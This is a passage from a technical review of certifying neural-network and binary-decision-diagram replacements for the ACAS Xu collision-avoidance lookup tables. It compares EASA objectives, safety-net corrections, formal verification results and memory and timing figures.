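The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is less detailed than EASA's papers. It sets out principles, such as starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards where possible. It also distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from systems that continue to learn. Networks that copy a table are in the first group, which is easier to assure. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) compares the two agencies' frameworks and recommends harmonising them or, where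 that fails, finding a practical way for both to coexist. Differences between the frameworks would be awkward for collision avoidance because aircraft from both regions share airspace and have to coordinate their manoeuvres.

### ACAS Xu as EASA's test case

EASA launched a two-year project called MLEAP to find out which methods could meet its objectives. The European Union funded it, and Airbus Protect and the French organisations LNE and Numalis carried it out. They used three test cases with different targets. A system that transcribes air traffic control radio was allowed to get up to 10% of words wrong, a system that looks for damage on aircraft had to reach 95% accuracy, and the ACAS Xu model had to fit the lookup tables completely.

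The MLEAP project compared open-source ACAS Xu models with Airbus's own. It also used the ACAS Xu data to test methods for judging whether a data set is complete and representative. The consortium found that no single method was enough, and that all gave vague results that an expert had to interpret. It also warned that some theoretical measures of how well a model will handle new data give better values to models that do worse.

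Whether the data is complete is easier to answer for ACAS Xu than for the other two cases. The table lists every grid point with its correct advisory, whereas nobody can list every way a controller might pronounce an instruction. Engineers can therefore train and test a network on the same full set of data. This would normally be a serious mistake, because a model can memorise its examples and fail on new ones, but here the aim is for the network to memorise the table.

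Most learned systems lack this advantage, so the obstacles below are close to a best case.

### What counts as a correct advisory

The ten Reluplex properties are too narrow to serve as a specification. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) adds that the properties have no explicit link to the ACAS Xu standard, and proposes using the table itself as the requirement. The standard already relies on the table, so an authority that accepts the standard has also accepted the table.

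This answer does not settle how much of the table a network has to reproduce. Christensen and colleagues train their networks to output only the best advisory, not the scores. They argue that this changes nothing at the grid points, because HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS always issue the advisory with the best score. The full ACAS Xu also uses the scores, so its specification would have to include them and set a limit on their error. No fixed limit is obviously safe, because the best two scores can be so close that a small error changes which is best.

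### Errors between grid points

A network can match the table at every grid point and still give a strange advisory between them. Damour and colleagues divide the inputs into boxes whose corners are grid points. They accept a network's advisory anywhere in a box if the table gives that advisory at one or more of the corners. If the table gives "clear of conflict" (COC) at every corner, the network has to give COC throughout the box. If the table gives COC at some corners and strong left at the others, the network may give either.

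This is a reasonable rule, but it does not always match a system that interpolates. Suppose two neighbouring grid points have these invented costs, and the lowest cost wins:

| | COC | Weak left | Weak right | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grid point | 1 | 0 | 5 | weak left |
| Second grid point | 1 | 5 | 0 | weak right |
| Halfway, interpolated | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | COC |

At the halfway point, a system that interpolates issues "clear of conflict" (COC). Under the rule, a network may turn in either direction there but may not issue COC. The specification must therefore define how the system reads the table as well as what the table contains.

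Christensen and colleagues round every input to the nearest grid point before they use the network, so it receives only inputs that they have checked. But rounding can misplace the intruder. The grid for HorizontalCAS has a bearing every 9°, so the error can reach 4.5°, which is about 3,100 ft sideways at a distance of 40,000 ft. They acknowledge that their guarantee applies only to the grid points and leave the space between them for future work.

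The objectives also cover stability and robustness. In a presentation on certifying machine learning, Collins Aerospace (2023) uses "stability" for the response to small changes around the training points and "robustness" for the response near the edge of the operational domain. For a network that copies the table, a simple range check can catch inputs outside the domain. Stability is harder to define because even a perfect copy has to switch advisories somewhere, and a small change in input there can change the advisory.

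In a joint project, Collins and EASA studied formal proofs as evidence that a network meets these objectives. EASA (2023) reports that the proof tools need to handle larger models before they are widely useful. The ACAS Xu networks are among the few that are already small enough for them.

### Limits on the error that are too loose to use

For objective LM-04, an applicant has to say how often the model could be wrong on inputs outside its training data. Learning theory provides such limits, called generalization bounds. One of the simplest applies to a model that makes no errors on *n* randomly chosen examples. With 95% confidence, its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

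(ln *H* + ln 20) / *n*

where *H* is the number of different models that training could have produced. The more models there are to choose from, the more likely it is that one of them fits the examples by luck.

If each parameter of a released ACAS Xu network takes 32 bits, there are at most 2⁴²⁵⁷⁶⁰ possible networks, so ln *H* is about 295,000. The 2016 table has about 2.7 million states for each of the 45 networks. Even if a network matched the table in all of them, and they were a random sample of real encounters, the formula would guarantee only an error rate below 11%. Guaranteeing an error rate below one in a million would take about 295 billion examples.

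More refined bounds exist, but EASA notes in its guidance that they are often too loose for large networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data. Christensen and colleagues replace the statistical estimate with a complete check. Comparing the network with the table at every grid point and storing a correction for each error reduces the error at those points to zero.

Proposed Issue 03 splits the objective in two. Applicants would have to give one limit before they test the model and confirm its performance afterwards. The complete check satisfies the second part, but the theory for the first is as loose as before, and Christensen and colleagues offer no replacement. An authority could reasonably waive the prediction once it has the exact result, but whether it can depends on the draft's final wording.

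### How much testing is enough

Code coverage reveals little about how thoroughly a network has been tested, so engineers need another measure of test completeness. For LM-16, EASA expects tests to cover all pairs of input parameter values.

On the grid that Boniol and colleagues describe, the five inputs to one network have 41, 39, 39, 12 and 12 values. Testing every pair of input values takes at least 1,599 tests, because each of the 41 distances must appear with each of the 39 bearings. A well-chosen set not much larger could cover all the pairs. But the grid has almost nine million combinations, so such a set could leave more than 99.9% of them untested and miss a fault that appears only at one particular combination of distance, bearing and speed.

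Checking every combination removes the problem, and with only five inputs it is feasible.

### The computer on the aircraft

Engineers usually train a network on graphics processors and would then convert it to run on a certified avionics computer. The two kinds of hardware may round differently, which can change the advisory when two scores are almost equal. EASA's separate objectives for the trained model and the implemented one should catch such differences.

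The most direct approach is to repeat the complete check on the aircraft's own hardware. Christensen and colleagues measured about 20 microseconds per evaluation for HorizontalCAS on a desktop processor. At that speed, checking the 449 million states of the larger ACAS Xu tables would take two and a half hours. A processor 50 times slower would need about five days, which is still practical. Christensen and colleagues count IMP-11 as satisfied, but they report results only from a workstation, so a manufacturer would still have to run the check on the aircraft's hardware.

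Timing is less of an obstacle. A network does the same multiplications and additions for every input, so its longest running time is easy to estimate. If an advisory with several intruders takes 500 evaluations, the workstation needs 10 milliseconds. A processor 50 times slower would need half of the one second available. But the published times are averages, while engineers following DO-178C consider the worst case, and the time to search a stored list of corrections can vary from one input to another.

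### Starting again after each retraining

When engineers change one line of a conventional program, they can trace which requirements and tests the change affects and recheck only those. Retraining a network changes nearly all of its weights. Even with the same table, a second training run usually produces a different network, so evidence about the old one does not apply to the new one.

Collision avoidance tables change during development. Katz and colleagues report that engineers spent 15 months tuning ACAS X. With networks, every new table would also need new training and new proofs.

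The best remedy is to automate the comparison with the table. Checking the grid points takes hours or days, but proofs covering the space between them take much longer. For a single network, with both speeds fixed and no vertical separation, Damour and colleagues needed 48 to 63 hours to settle the difficult boxes. Including all the speeds would make 121 times as many boxes, which would take eight to ten months of computing at the same rate, although engineers could divide the boxes among many computers.

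### An assurance case for a hybrid controller

An assurance case is an argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) presents one for a hybrid version of ACAS Xu, in which networks give most advisories and a small extract of the table, called a safety net, gives the rest. The case is based on the draft that became ARP6983.

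All five researchers had also worked on the 2021 paper by Damour and colleagues, which describes a case with 120 elements. Its central argument has six steps:

1. **The table defines correct behaviour.** The support for this is that authorities have recognised the standardised table. It holds for the advisories at the grid points, but between them it depends on how the system reads the table.
2. **A network is correct in a box if it gives only advisories that the table gives at the box's corners.** In 87% of the boxes the table gives a single advisory, so the network has no freedom. In the other 13%, the rule accepts any of two or more advisories.
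3. **Formal verification has identified every box where a network might break this rule.** The tools place a box on the list unless they can prove it correct, so an inconclusive result is harmless. A false proof is not, and rounding errors can cause one. An authority would therefore want evidence about the tools as well.
4. **In flight, the system recognises these boxes and uses the table's own entries.** Conventional software does this, so DO-178C applies in full.
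5. **The hybrid controller therefore gives an acceptable advisory everywhere.** This follows from the other steps, but only for the inputs that the verification covered. The researchers fixed the speeds at 438 ft per second (260 knots) for the ownship and 414 ft per second (245 knots) for the intruder. They say this is the worst case "most of the time", which is too weak for a claim about every speed.
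6. **Simulated encounters confirm the result.** The researchers compare complete flights with the hybrid controller and with the table, in case the rule for single advisories has missed something.

The last step answers a "defeater", a stated reason why a conclusion might be false. Here, the defeater is that agreement with standardised data may not be enough to show that the whole system conforms. Writing down such doubts gives the authority something specific to challenge, whereas a long list of completed tests can hide them.

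The weakest part of the argument is that it covers only two speeds, a restriction that more computing time could remove. The authorities need to decide which specification to use. Gabreau and colleagues stress that the case reflects their own reading of an unfinished standard and may have to change in parts.

### Whether any learned logic has been certified

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an aviation authority certifying a collision avoidance system with learned logic. *Xwing and Daedalean join forces to advance AI*, a company announcement published on Airframer in December 2023, stated that no safety-critical application of machine learning had yet reached the cockpit in civil aviation. The standard that should make such approvals routine is still a draft, and its first edition will exclude the most critical functions.

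The FAA can approve a deviation from a Technical Standard Order if the applicant shows that its design is equally safe. An applicant who wanted to replace the ACAS Xu table with a network would have to show this without an agreed method for doing so. The network would save memory but add no new function.

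## Combining a network with a small table of corrections

A safety net lets a manufacturer use a network without trusting it everywhere, because the table's entries replace the network's output wherever the two might disagree. This saves memory only if the network matches the table often enough to keep the safety net small.

### Proving agreement box by box

Damour and colleagues proposed this design for ACAS Xu in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They trained networks of several shapes on every state in the table and kept two for the next stage. The first, regular50, has the same shape as the released networks, with six hidden layers of 50 units. The second, decreasing128, has four hidden layers that shrink from 128 units to 16.

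Sudden jumps in the costs made the table hard to copy. At distances below 5,000 ft, the costs switch quickly from 0 to 15,000. After a turn advisory, the cost of "clear of conflict" (COC) also jumps locally by 4,000, probably because of the same penalty that Julian and colleagues removed from their training data.

Christensen and colleagues report that the two best designs from this work agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases. Beyond 10,000 ft, about 95% of the table's advisories are COC, so a program that always advised COC would agree with the table about as often at that range. Below 5,000 ft, only 15% are COC, and the networks became less accurate as the distance shrank.

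Damour and colleagues then checked the boxes between the grid points. A box passes if every advisory the network can give inside it is one that the table gives at one or more of its corners. DeepPoly, a fast tool that calculates bounds on the network's outputs, checked all the boxes in about 15 minutes. The exact solvers Reluplex and Planet took another two to three days on the boxes that DeepPoly could not settle. Most of the difficult boxes were in regions where the table advises a turn.

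There are 304,000 boxes when both speeds are fixed and τ is zero. Including all the speeds in the table would increase this to about 36.8 million.

### Including the speeds

Claire Pagetti of the French research agency ONERA, who worked on the 2021 paper, later presented results for both settings. The table below shows the figures from Pagetti (2023), in *CertifAI*, with the networks' names as they appear on the slides.

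| Network | Fixed speeds: boxes passed | Fixed speeds: time | All speeds: boxes passed | All speeds: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex NN | 84% | 5 days | – | over a year |
| adversarial | 94% | 17 hours | 93.4% | 29 days |
| corner | 90% | 32 hours | – | over a month |
| deellip | 92% | 26 minutes | 92.9% | 3 days |

A suitable network therefore reduces the time for all speeds to days, compared with the eight to ten months implied by the 2021 rate. The name "deellip" matches DEEL-LIP, a software library for training networks whose outputs cannot change faster than a set limit. This limit makes the outputs easier to bound.

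However, the safety net becomes much larger. Between 2.4 and 2.6 million boxes fail at all speeds. The 2021 design uses four bytes for each variable's lower limit and four for its upper limit, or 40 bytes for a box with five variables. The limits would take about 100 MB, not counting the table's entries. Storing grid positions instead of full coordinates would reduce this to about 13 MB.

### Conflicting sizes

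Published sources give different sizes for the 2021 design. Christensen and colleagues report 122 MB for the regular50 networks and 218 MB for the decreasing ones, plus safety nets of 162 kB and 39 kB.

The reported network sizes look far too high. One regular50 network has 13,305 parameters and takes up 53 kB, so 122 MB would hold about 2,300 of them. The 2021 paper also gives 150 MB for the 45 released networks, which need only 2.4 MB. Pagetti later gave the size of the networks as 3 MB.

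A misplaced decimal point may explain the first figure. The 2021 paper counts 23 tables, and 23 regular50 networks would take 1.22 MB. That size would also fit the paper's remark that the failed boxes need about a tenth as much memory as the networks. But 23 decreasing128 networks would take 1.08 MB, so a misplaced decimal point does not explain the 218 MB figure.

The size of the safety net is also uncertain. The text of the 2021 paper gives about 4 kB for each design, enough for only about 170 boxes. Pagetti's pass rates imply that between 18,000 and 49,000 boxes fail at fixed speeds, which would take up 0.4 to 1.2 MB.

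A third figure, 65 MB, comes from Arthur Clavière's 2023 doctoral thesis. Boniol and colleagues quote it as the approximate combined size of the networks and safety net when one of the table's variables is fixed. The 2021 study fixed three variables, which makes the problem much smaller, so the two results do not contradict each other.

### Checking every grid point

Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) describe a simpler version in *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (2024). It stores individual grid points instead of boxes to mark where the network is wrong. Finding these points requires only comparing the network with every table entry, without proof tools.

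In their 2026 study, Christensen and colleagues tested how small such a system can be for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They compared ReLU with LeakyReLU, which lets a small fraction of a negative value through, and GELU, which replaces ReLU's corner at zero with a smooth curve. They also varied the number of layers, the number of units per layer, and whether they trained the network on all the scores or only the best advisory. They trained every combination five times.

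Networks with ReLU activations needed the fewest corrections, and three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. Wider networks did not improve the typical result, and their results varied more between training runs. Training on the best advisory reduced corrections at least tenfold compared with training on the scores, particularly in small networks. Damour and colleagues had found the opposite, but they had tried this kind of training on only one shape of network.

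The final systems use the best of the five runs for each network:

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Hidden layers | 3 of 100 units | 5 of 100 units |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average agreement before correction | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
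| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Average time per advisory | 20 µs | 46 µs |

(Julian and Kochenderfer gave 21.8 million states for HorizontalCAS, but their 40.6 MB table has room for only about two million states with five scores each.)

VerticalCAS has lower average agreement than HorizontalCAS, but its median network needed corrections on a 10 to 100 times smaller share of the grid. A few poor networks among the nine could explain this, since they would lower the average but hardly affect the median.

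Christensen and colleagues think HorizontalCAS is harder to learn because its angles jump between −180° and 180°. Bak and Tran also suspected that this jump contributed to one of the near mid-air collisions they found. Giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle would remove the jump, but Christensen and colleagues left this for later work.

The run times are averages on a workstation. Pagetti gives a worst case of 6.1 million clock cycles for a decreasing128 network on a small ARM processor, or about a tenth of a second at 60 MHz. A single evaluation would fit easily into the one-second cycle, but the hundreds that ACAS Xu may need for several intruders would not. The worst case also excludes the time needed to search for a correction.

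### One query through the system

Suppose HorizontalCAS last advised COC, and the aircraft will lose vertical separation in 7 seconds. The intruder is 9,400 ft away at a bearing of 31°, with a relative heading of −95°. The DLR system handles this as follows:

1. It checks that every value is within the range the system covers.
2. It rounds the state to the nearest grid point, which has τ = 5 seconds, a distance of 9,000 ft, a bearing of 27° and a relative heading of −99°.
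3. It selects the network and the correction table for a previous advisory of COC and τ = 5 seconds.
4. It searches the correction table for the other three values. If they are there, it issues the stored advisory and does not use the network.
5. If they are not there, it runs the network and issues the advisory with the highest output.

The search has to come first because nothing in the network's output shows whether it is wrong.

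The 2021 design follows the same order but does not round. It finds the box that contains the exact state and uses the table's entries if that box is on the list of failures.

### Whether the network saves memory

The corrections take up 99.4% of the VerticalCAS system's storage, although they cover only 2.2% of the grid points. Each correction takes about 280 bytes because the search structure stores the coordinates of every point along with other data. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format with 17 bytes per correction would shrink the whole system to about 20 MiB.

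They describe the HorizontalCAS system as almost three orders of magnitude smaller than a 4 GiB table, but that table size is for ACAS Xu, which covers many speeds that HorizontalCAS leaves out. Compared with the two systems' own tables, which are 40.6 MB and 1.22 GB, the reductions are about eightfold and fivefold.

Those tables also contain scores, which the DLR system does not keep. A fairer comparison is with a plain list of the best advisory for each grid point, stored in a fixed order so that it needs no coordinates. At one byte per advisory, the list would take 2.2 MB for HorizontalCAS and 36.5 MB for VerticalCAS. Both lists are smaller than the systems in the study, and the HorizontalCAS list is smaller than the HorizontalCAS networks alone. With two advisories in each byte, the VerticalCAS list would take about 18 MB, slightly less than the compact format. For these two research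 systems, the networks therefore save no memory compared with a plain list of the same advisories.

The result could be different for ACAS Xu. A plain list of advisories for the 449 million states in the tables that Boniol and colleagues describe would take 449 MB at one byte each, or about 170 MB at three bits each. If networks agreed with these tables in 99.65% of states, they would need about 1.6 million corrections, which would take 33 MB in a compact format. It is unclear whether networks could agree that often, since the released ones often disagreed with these tables about turns.

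Christensen and colleagues estimate that each ACAS Xu network in a full-scale system would have to cover 1.2 billion grid points, instead of the 53,792 in their smaller system. The tables Boniol and colleagues describe are much coarser, with about nine million states for each combination of previous advisory and τ.

### What "100% correct" means

Christensen and colleagues describe the DLR system's outputs as 100% correct across the discretised input space, which consists only of the grid points.

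Suppose the table and the network both advise weak left at distances of 9,000 and 11,000 ft, but the network advises strong right between 9,800 and 10,200 ft. A check of the whole box would find this error, but a check of only the grid points would miss it. In the DLR system the fault is harmless because, with rounding, the network never receives a distance of 10,000 ft. If a manufacturer removed the rounding, the fault could appear in flight.

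In this example, rounding can misplace the intruder by up to 1,000 ft in distance, as well as adding an error in bearing. It also removes the smooth transitions that Julian and colleagues credited for their networks' good results in simulation. However, a rounded system is easier to analyse over a whole flight with a method like Bak and Tran's.

The guarantee from the 2021 design applies to exact positions, so it does not depend on rounding, but it allows the network more than one advisory in 13% of the boxes.

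In both designs, "correct" means that the system agrees with the table, which may itself be wrong. Boniol and colleagues found that their ACAS Xu tables violate four of the ten Reluplex properties for at least one previous advisory, though some of those properties may be poor requirements.

### The cost of dropping the scores

The DLR system has no scores, so it cannot average them over an intruder's possible positions or combine them across several intruders the way ACAS Xu does. It also cannot find the second-best advisory when a message from another aircraft rules out the best one.

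The networks that Damour and colleagues chose do estimate the costs, but the proofs check only which advisory is best. In the following invented example, the lowest cost wins and the system adds the costs for two intruders:

| | Left | Right | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, intruder A | 1 | 2 | left |
| Table, intruder B | 4 | 2 | right |
| Table, total | 5 | 4 | right |
| Network, intruder A | 0 | 3 | left |
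| Network, intruder B | 3.5 | 2.5 | right |
| Network, total | 3.5 | 5.5 | left |

The network agrees with the table for each intruder separately, so the safety net stores no correction. But for the two together, the network advises a turn in the opposite direction from the table. The same can happen with a single intruder if A and B are two equally likely positions for it.

A safety net could also protect the scores by storing every point where the network's error exceeds a set limit, but it would then need many more corrections. Even when only the best advisory has to be right, a network that learns the scores needs about ten times as many corrections, judging by the DLR comparison. If that factor applied to the final VerticalCAS system, the corrections would take more than 2 GiB in their present format, while the original table takes 1.22 GB.

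### Whether the EASA argument works

Christensen and colleagues say their complete check meets or helps to meet eleven EASA objectives. Their argument is convincing for measuring performance (LM-09) and for verifying the model against its requirements (LM-10), provided the requirement is the table's advisory at each grid point. It is also convincing for completeness (LM-16).

The approach provides weaker evidence of stability (LM-12). The researchers treat stability as a result of having the right advisory at every grid point. But a small sensor error can move the intruder across the midpoint between two grid points and change the advisory, and the system has no scores that it could average to reduce this effect. An applicant would therefore need separate evidence, for example from simulations with noisy sensors.

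For robustness (LM-13), another part of the aircraft has to handle any input that the range check finds outside the system's limits.

The DLR method also does not fit directly into the assurance case by Gabreau and colleagues, which relies on proofs for whole boxes. An applicant would have to replace those proofs with an argument that rounding is safe.

Christensen and colleagues point out that even their worst network would meet the objectives, because the correction table corrects every error. If a network were wrong everywhere, the correction table would contain the whole original table. The safety argument therefore depends less on the network's quality than on the conventional software around it.

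That software has to select the right files and search them correctly. DLR's *SafetyNet Manifest*, the specification for the system's files, requires that at least one network or table covers every allowed input, and that no input has two competing networks or tables. The correction table must also indicate when to pass a query to the network. The specification's automatic format check cannot test all of these rules, so a manufacturer needs a separate program that can. If that program missed a gap in the correction table, the network's wrong advisory would reach the pilot.

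## Compressing the table exactly with binary decision diagrams

A plain list of the best advisory at every grid point would take 449 MB for the ACAS Xu tables. Neighbouring entries are usually the same, and Boniol and colleagues removed this repetition with binary decision diagrams (BDDs), graphs that store a yes-or-no function exactly and share its repeated parts. Their version takes about 12 MB, gives the table's advisory at every grid point, and needs no training or safety net.

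### A diagram with three questions

Suppose a simple system alerts if the intruder is near and is also either ahead or closing. A decision tree that asks "ahead?", then "closing?", then "near?" contains seven questions, because each answer leads to its own copy of the next question. Two rules make it smaller:

- if two parts of the tree are identical, keep one and send both paths to it
- if both answers to a question lead to the same place, remove the question

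Only three questions remain:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ahead? | go to 3 | go to 2 |
| 2. Closing? | go to 3 | no alert |
| 3. Near? | alert | no alert |

Tripakis (2019), in *BDDs*, draws the same reduction in two steps, from seven questions to four and then to three.

The order of the questions affects the size of the diagram. If "near?" comes second and "closing?" last, the diagram needs four questions. An intruder that is ahead and near triggers an alert at once, but one that is near and not ahead also requires the "closing?" question, so each path needs its own "near?" question.

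For a fixed order of the variables, each function has exactly one fully reduced diagram. *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (Bryant, 1992) explains that this makes it easy to test whether two functions are the same. It is also easy to test whether any input gives "yes", because if none does, the diagram shrinks to a single "no".

Engineers have rarely used BDDs to store control policies. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025) attributes this to the advantages of decision trees, which are easier to read. One drawback of BDDs is that quantities such as speed must first be converted into bits. This conversion loses no information for ACAS Xu, because the table already uses a small set of grid values for each quantity.

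### From a table to a diagram

Boniol and colleagues number the grid values and write each number in binary. The time τ and the two speeds need four bits each, and the distance and the two angles need six each, so a state takes 30 bits. The previous advisory needs no bits because each of its five values has a separate table.

The researchers use Gray code instead of ordinary binary because consecutive numbers in Gray code differ in only one bit. For example, 7 and 8 are 0100 and 1100 in Gray code, but 0111 and 1000 in ordinary binary, where all four bits differ. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so Gray code makes them more likely to share parts of the diagram.

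For each table, the program then builds five diagrams, one per advisory. The diagram for weak left, for example, returns "yes" for exactly those states in which the table advises weak left. The bits start in the order of the table's columns, and a standard software library then searches for a better order. For the table with strong right as the previous advisory, reordering reduced the diagram from 902,180 decision nodes to 483,638.

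The new order begins with the leading bits of the distance, the angles and the speeds, which divide the space into large regions, and puts τ last. When the researchers restarted the search from this order, the order barely changed, so they concluded that it is close to the best possible. However, this shows only that the search had settled, and a very different order might still be better.

For every state, exactly one of the five diagrams returns true. One diagram is therefore unnecessary, since the fifth advisory must be the right one if the other four diagrams all return false. Boniol and colleagues drop the largest diagram and join the other four into one, with two extra bits at the top that select which advisory to test.

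This saving makes a diagram return its dropped advisory (weak left, if the previous advisory was strong right) for any input that doesn't correspond to a state in the table. Only 8% of the roughly 1.07 billion possible 30-bit inputs do, so the surrounding software must check that every input is on the grid.

The researchers converted the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code and compared the code's output with every table entry. After a change to the table, engineers could repeat both steps without training a neural network.

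### Size and speed

The sizes in megabytes, by previous advisory, are:

| | COC | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 944 | 944 | 944 | 944 | 944 |
| BDD | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Nine networks, without corrections | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The BDDs are 340 to 520 times smaller than the tables, but the tables also hold the scores. Boniol and colleagues suggest dividing the table's size by ten for a fairer comparison, which gives 94 MB, or about one byte per state. A list with three bits per advisory would take 34 MB per table, still 12 to 19 times the size of the BDDs.

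The networks are even smaller than the BDDs, but reproducing the tables exactly would also require storing corrections for the networks' errors. If the networks agreed with these tables in 99.65% of states, the corrections would take 33 MB with four bytes for each of the five coordinates. Using 30 bits per state, as the BDDs do, plus three for the advisory would reduce that to about 6.5 MB. The networks and packed corrections together would take about 9 MB, slightly less than the five BDDs. At 98% agreement, they would take about 40 MB.

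The researchers timed 10 million random states on a desktop computer and four small boards, using the table for a previous advisory of strong right. They also tested the BDD on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. Times are in microseconds.

| Computer | Network, average | BDD, average | Network, slowest | BDD, slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 1.6 | 0.45 | 3,010 | 2,640 |
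| BeagleBone Green | 514 | 7.4 | 16,358 | 5,786 |
| BeagleBone X15 | 72 | 2.9 | 5,267 | 1,064 |
| RISC-V board | 279 | 5.4 | 4,574 | 404 |
| Kria KR260 | 199 | 3.1 | 1,400 | 188 |
| FPGA | – | 1.4 | – | 2.2 |

On the small boards, the BDD was 25 to 70 times as fast as the networks on average. On the two BeagleBones, however, its slowest times were hundreds of times longer than its average. The diagram itself cannot be the cause, because it requires at most 30 checks of a state for each advisory tested. Interruptions from other software are a more likely explanation. The FPGA, which had no such interruptions, never took longer than 2.2 microseconds, but one BDD filled more than 70% of its fast memory, so all five would not fit at once.

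Some of the other timings look unreliable. The shortest time recorded for the network on the desktop was 9 nanoseconds, far too short for the 13,000 multiplications in one evaluation. A table lookup took 123 microseconds on average, although reading a few numbers from memory normally takes less than one microsecond. The program may have been reading the table from disk.

### What the diagrams leave out

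The BDDs store only the best advisory for each state, not the scores. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that the BDDs cannot handle several intruders, because ACAS Xu combines the scores for each one. The BDDs fully support encounters with a single intruder only if the sensors give its exact position, because ACAS Xu otherwise averages the scores over several possible positions, but Boniol and colleagues describe these encounters as fully supported. The BDDs' speed would be most useful when the system has to evaluate hundreds of states a second, but it does this mainly to combine the scores that the BDDs leave out.

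Adding the scores would make the diagrams much larger. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing even just the lowest score in each state would take about 15 more bits. Each bit would need its own yes-or-no function, and the last digits of a score probably vary too irregularly for neighbouring states to share much of a diagram.

They suggest saving space by handling the obvious cases separately. If a simple rule identifies the regions where the advisory is always "clear of conflict" (COC), the diagram may give any answer there, and the program can choose whichever answers make the diagram smallest. It can do the same for the 92% of bit patterns that match no state.

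### Which properties the tables break

To check a property, the program builds a diagram of the states in the property's region and combines it with a diagram of the states where the table gives a forbidden advisory. If no state is in both, the property holds at every grid point. Otherwise, the combined diagram contains every counterexample, and each is also a counterexample for the original table.

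Boniol and colleagues checked the ten Reluplex properties this way. The middle column below lists the previous advisories that Katz and colleagues specified for each property.

| Property | Written for | Fails on the tables for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | COC, strong left, strong right |
| 2 | all four turns | COC, strong left, strong right |
| 3 and 4 | all, except COC at high τ | none |
| 5 | COC | weak right, strong right |
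| 6 | COC | none |
| 7 | COC | weak left, weak right |
| 8 | weak left | none |
| 9 | weak right | none |
| 10 | strong left | none |

Boniol and colleagues conclude that several properties proved for the networks fail on the tables. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because properties 3 to 10 hold on the tables they were written for. Properties 5 and 7 fail only on other tables, and Reluplex never proved property 7 for any network.

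Property 5 requires a strong right turn when an intruder is 250 to 400 ft away on the left. Its failures are not surprising, because they occur only when the ownship is already turning right. Property 7 rules out strong turns when the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for a long time. Its failures deserve more attention, because it is not obvious why the table would strengthen a weak turn in that situation.

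Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, which the BDDs do not contain. Property 1 limits the score of COC to 1,500, and property 2 requires that COC is not the worst-scoring advisory. The researchers must have restated both properties but do not explain how. The results for the two are identical, which would make sense if both became "the table advises COC".

That would be a stricter requirement. Suppose COC has a score of 900, weak left has a score of 800 and every other advisory has a higher score. Both original properties hold, but the table advises weak left because its score is lowest, so the restated version fails. The failures therefore do not show that the tables break the original properties. A short program that reads the scores in this region could check whether they do. In *Publications*, Boniol also lists a companion preprint on verifying the tables with BDDs.

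A turn in this region is not necessarily a mistake either. The intruder is at least 55,947 ft away, but the ownship is flying at 1,145 ft per second or more and could cover that distance in 49 seconds.

The positive results are also limited because they cover only grid points. The region for property 3 extends 3.4° to either side of straight ahead, so it contains only one of the 39 bearings if they are evenly spaced, about 9.5° apart. The region covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 ft, and the table has just 41 distances for a range of tens of thousands of feet. If none of them falls within those 300 ft, the region contains no states and the property holds automatically. The paper does not give the number of states in each region.

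Boniol and colleagues added an eleventh property, that the table advises COC if an intruder directly behind is flying in the same direction and no faster than the ownship. This property holds on all five tables. They chose it because it compares two variables, which they say is difficult for tools that describe regions as simple boxes. Because the comparison is linear, Reluplex can handle it too. BDDs have a clearer advantage with curved limits, such as a minimum distance at the closest point of approach, because a program can check each grid point against the exact formula.

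### Table or property

When a property fails on the table, either could be wrong. Boniol and colleagues raise this question and leave it open.

A manufacturer that wants to compress the table has to treat the table itself as the specification, because it is part of the standard and a compressed version that "corrected" a violation of a property would no longer conform. Some of the properties are also poor requirements. Property 5, for example, applies only once a near mid-air collision has begun.

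The committees that maintain the table have to consider that the table itself may contain errors, because the model and costs used to compute it can be wrong. The early ACAS X model, for example, left out approaches to parallel runways. Comparing a copy with the table cannot reveal such faults, but checking the table against an independent property can. If the table violates the property in some state, that is a reason to simulate the encounter from that state and find out whether the advisory leads to danger or only to an unnecessary turn.

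Properties derived from the motion of the aircraft suit this purpose better than most of the ten from 2017. An advisory that takes the aircraft out of a safe envelope like the one Teuber and colleagues used can make an avoidable collision unavoidable, which is clearly a fault. Their envelope covers vertical manoeuvres, so the horizontal tables would need a different one.

### Why the networks disagree with the tables

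Boniol and colleagues also compared the tables with five of the released networks, the first for each previous advisory:

| Previous advisory | Agreement where the table advises COC | Agreement where it advises a turn |
|---|---|---|
| COC | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| Weak left | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| Weak right | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| Strong left | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| Strong right | 98.22% | 59.87% |

They attribute the low agreement on turns to the regions' narrow shapes and complicated boundaries. This probably explains part of it, since Julian and colleagues also found turns harder to learn. But Julian and colleagues' single large network matched 90–94% of the turns in its own table. Irfan and colleagues' networks for small drones matched their own table in 94.4% of all states, although that figure includes the easier COC states.

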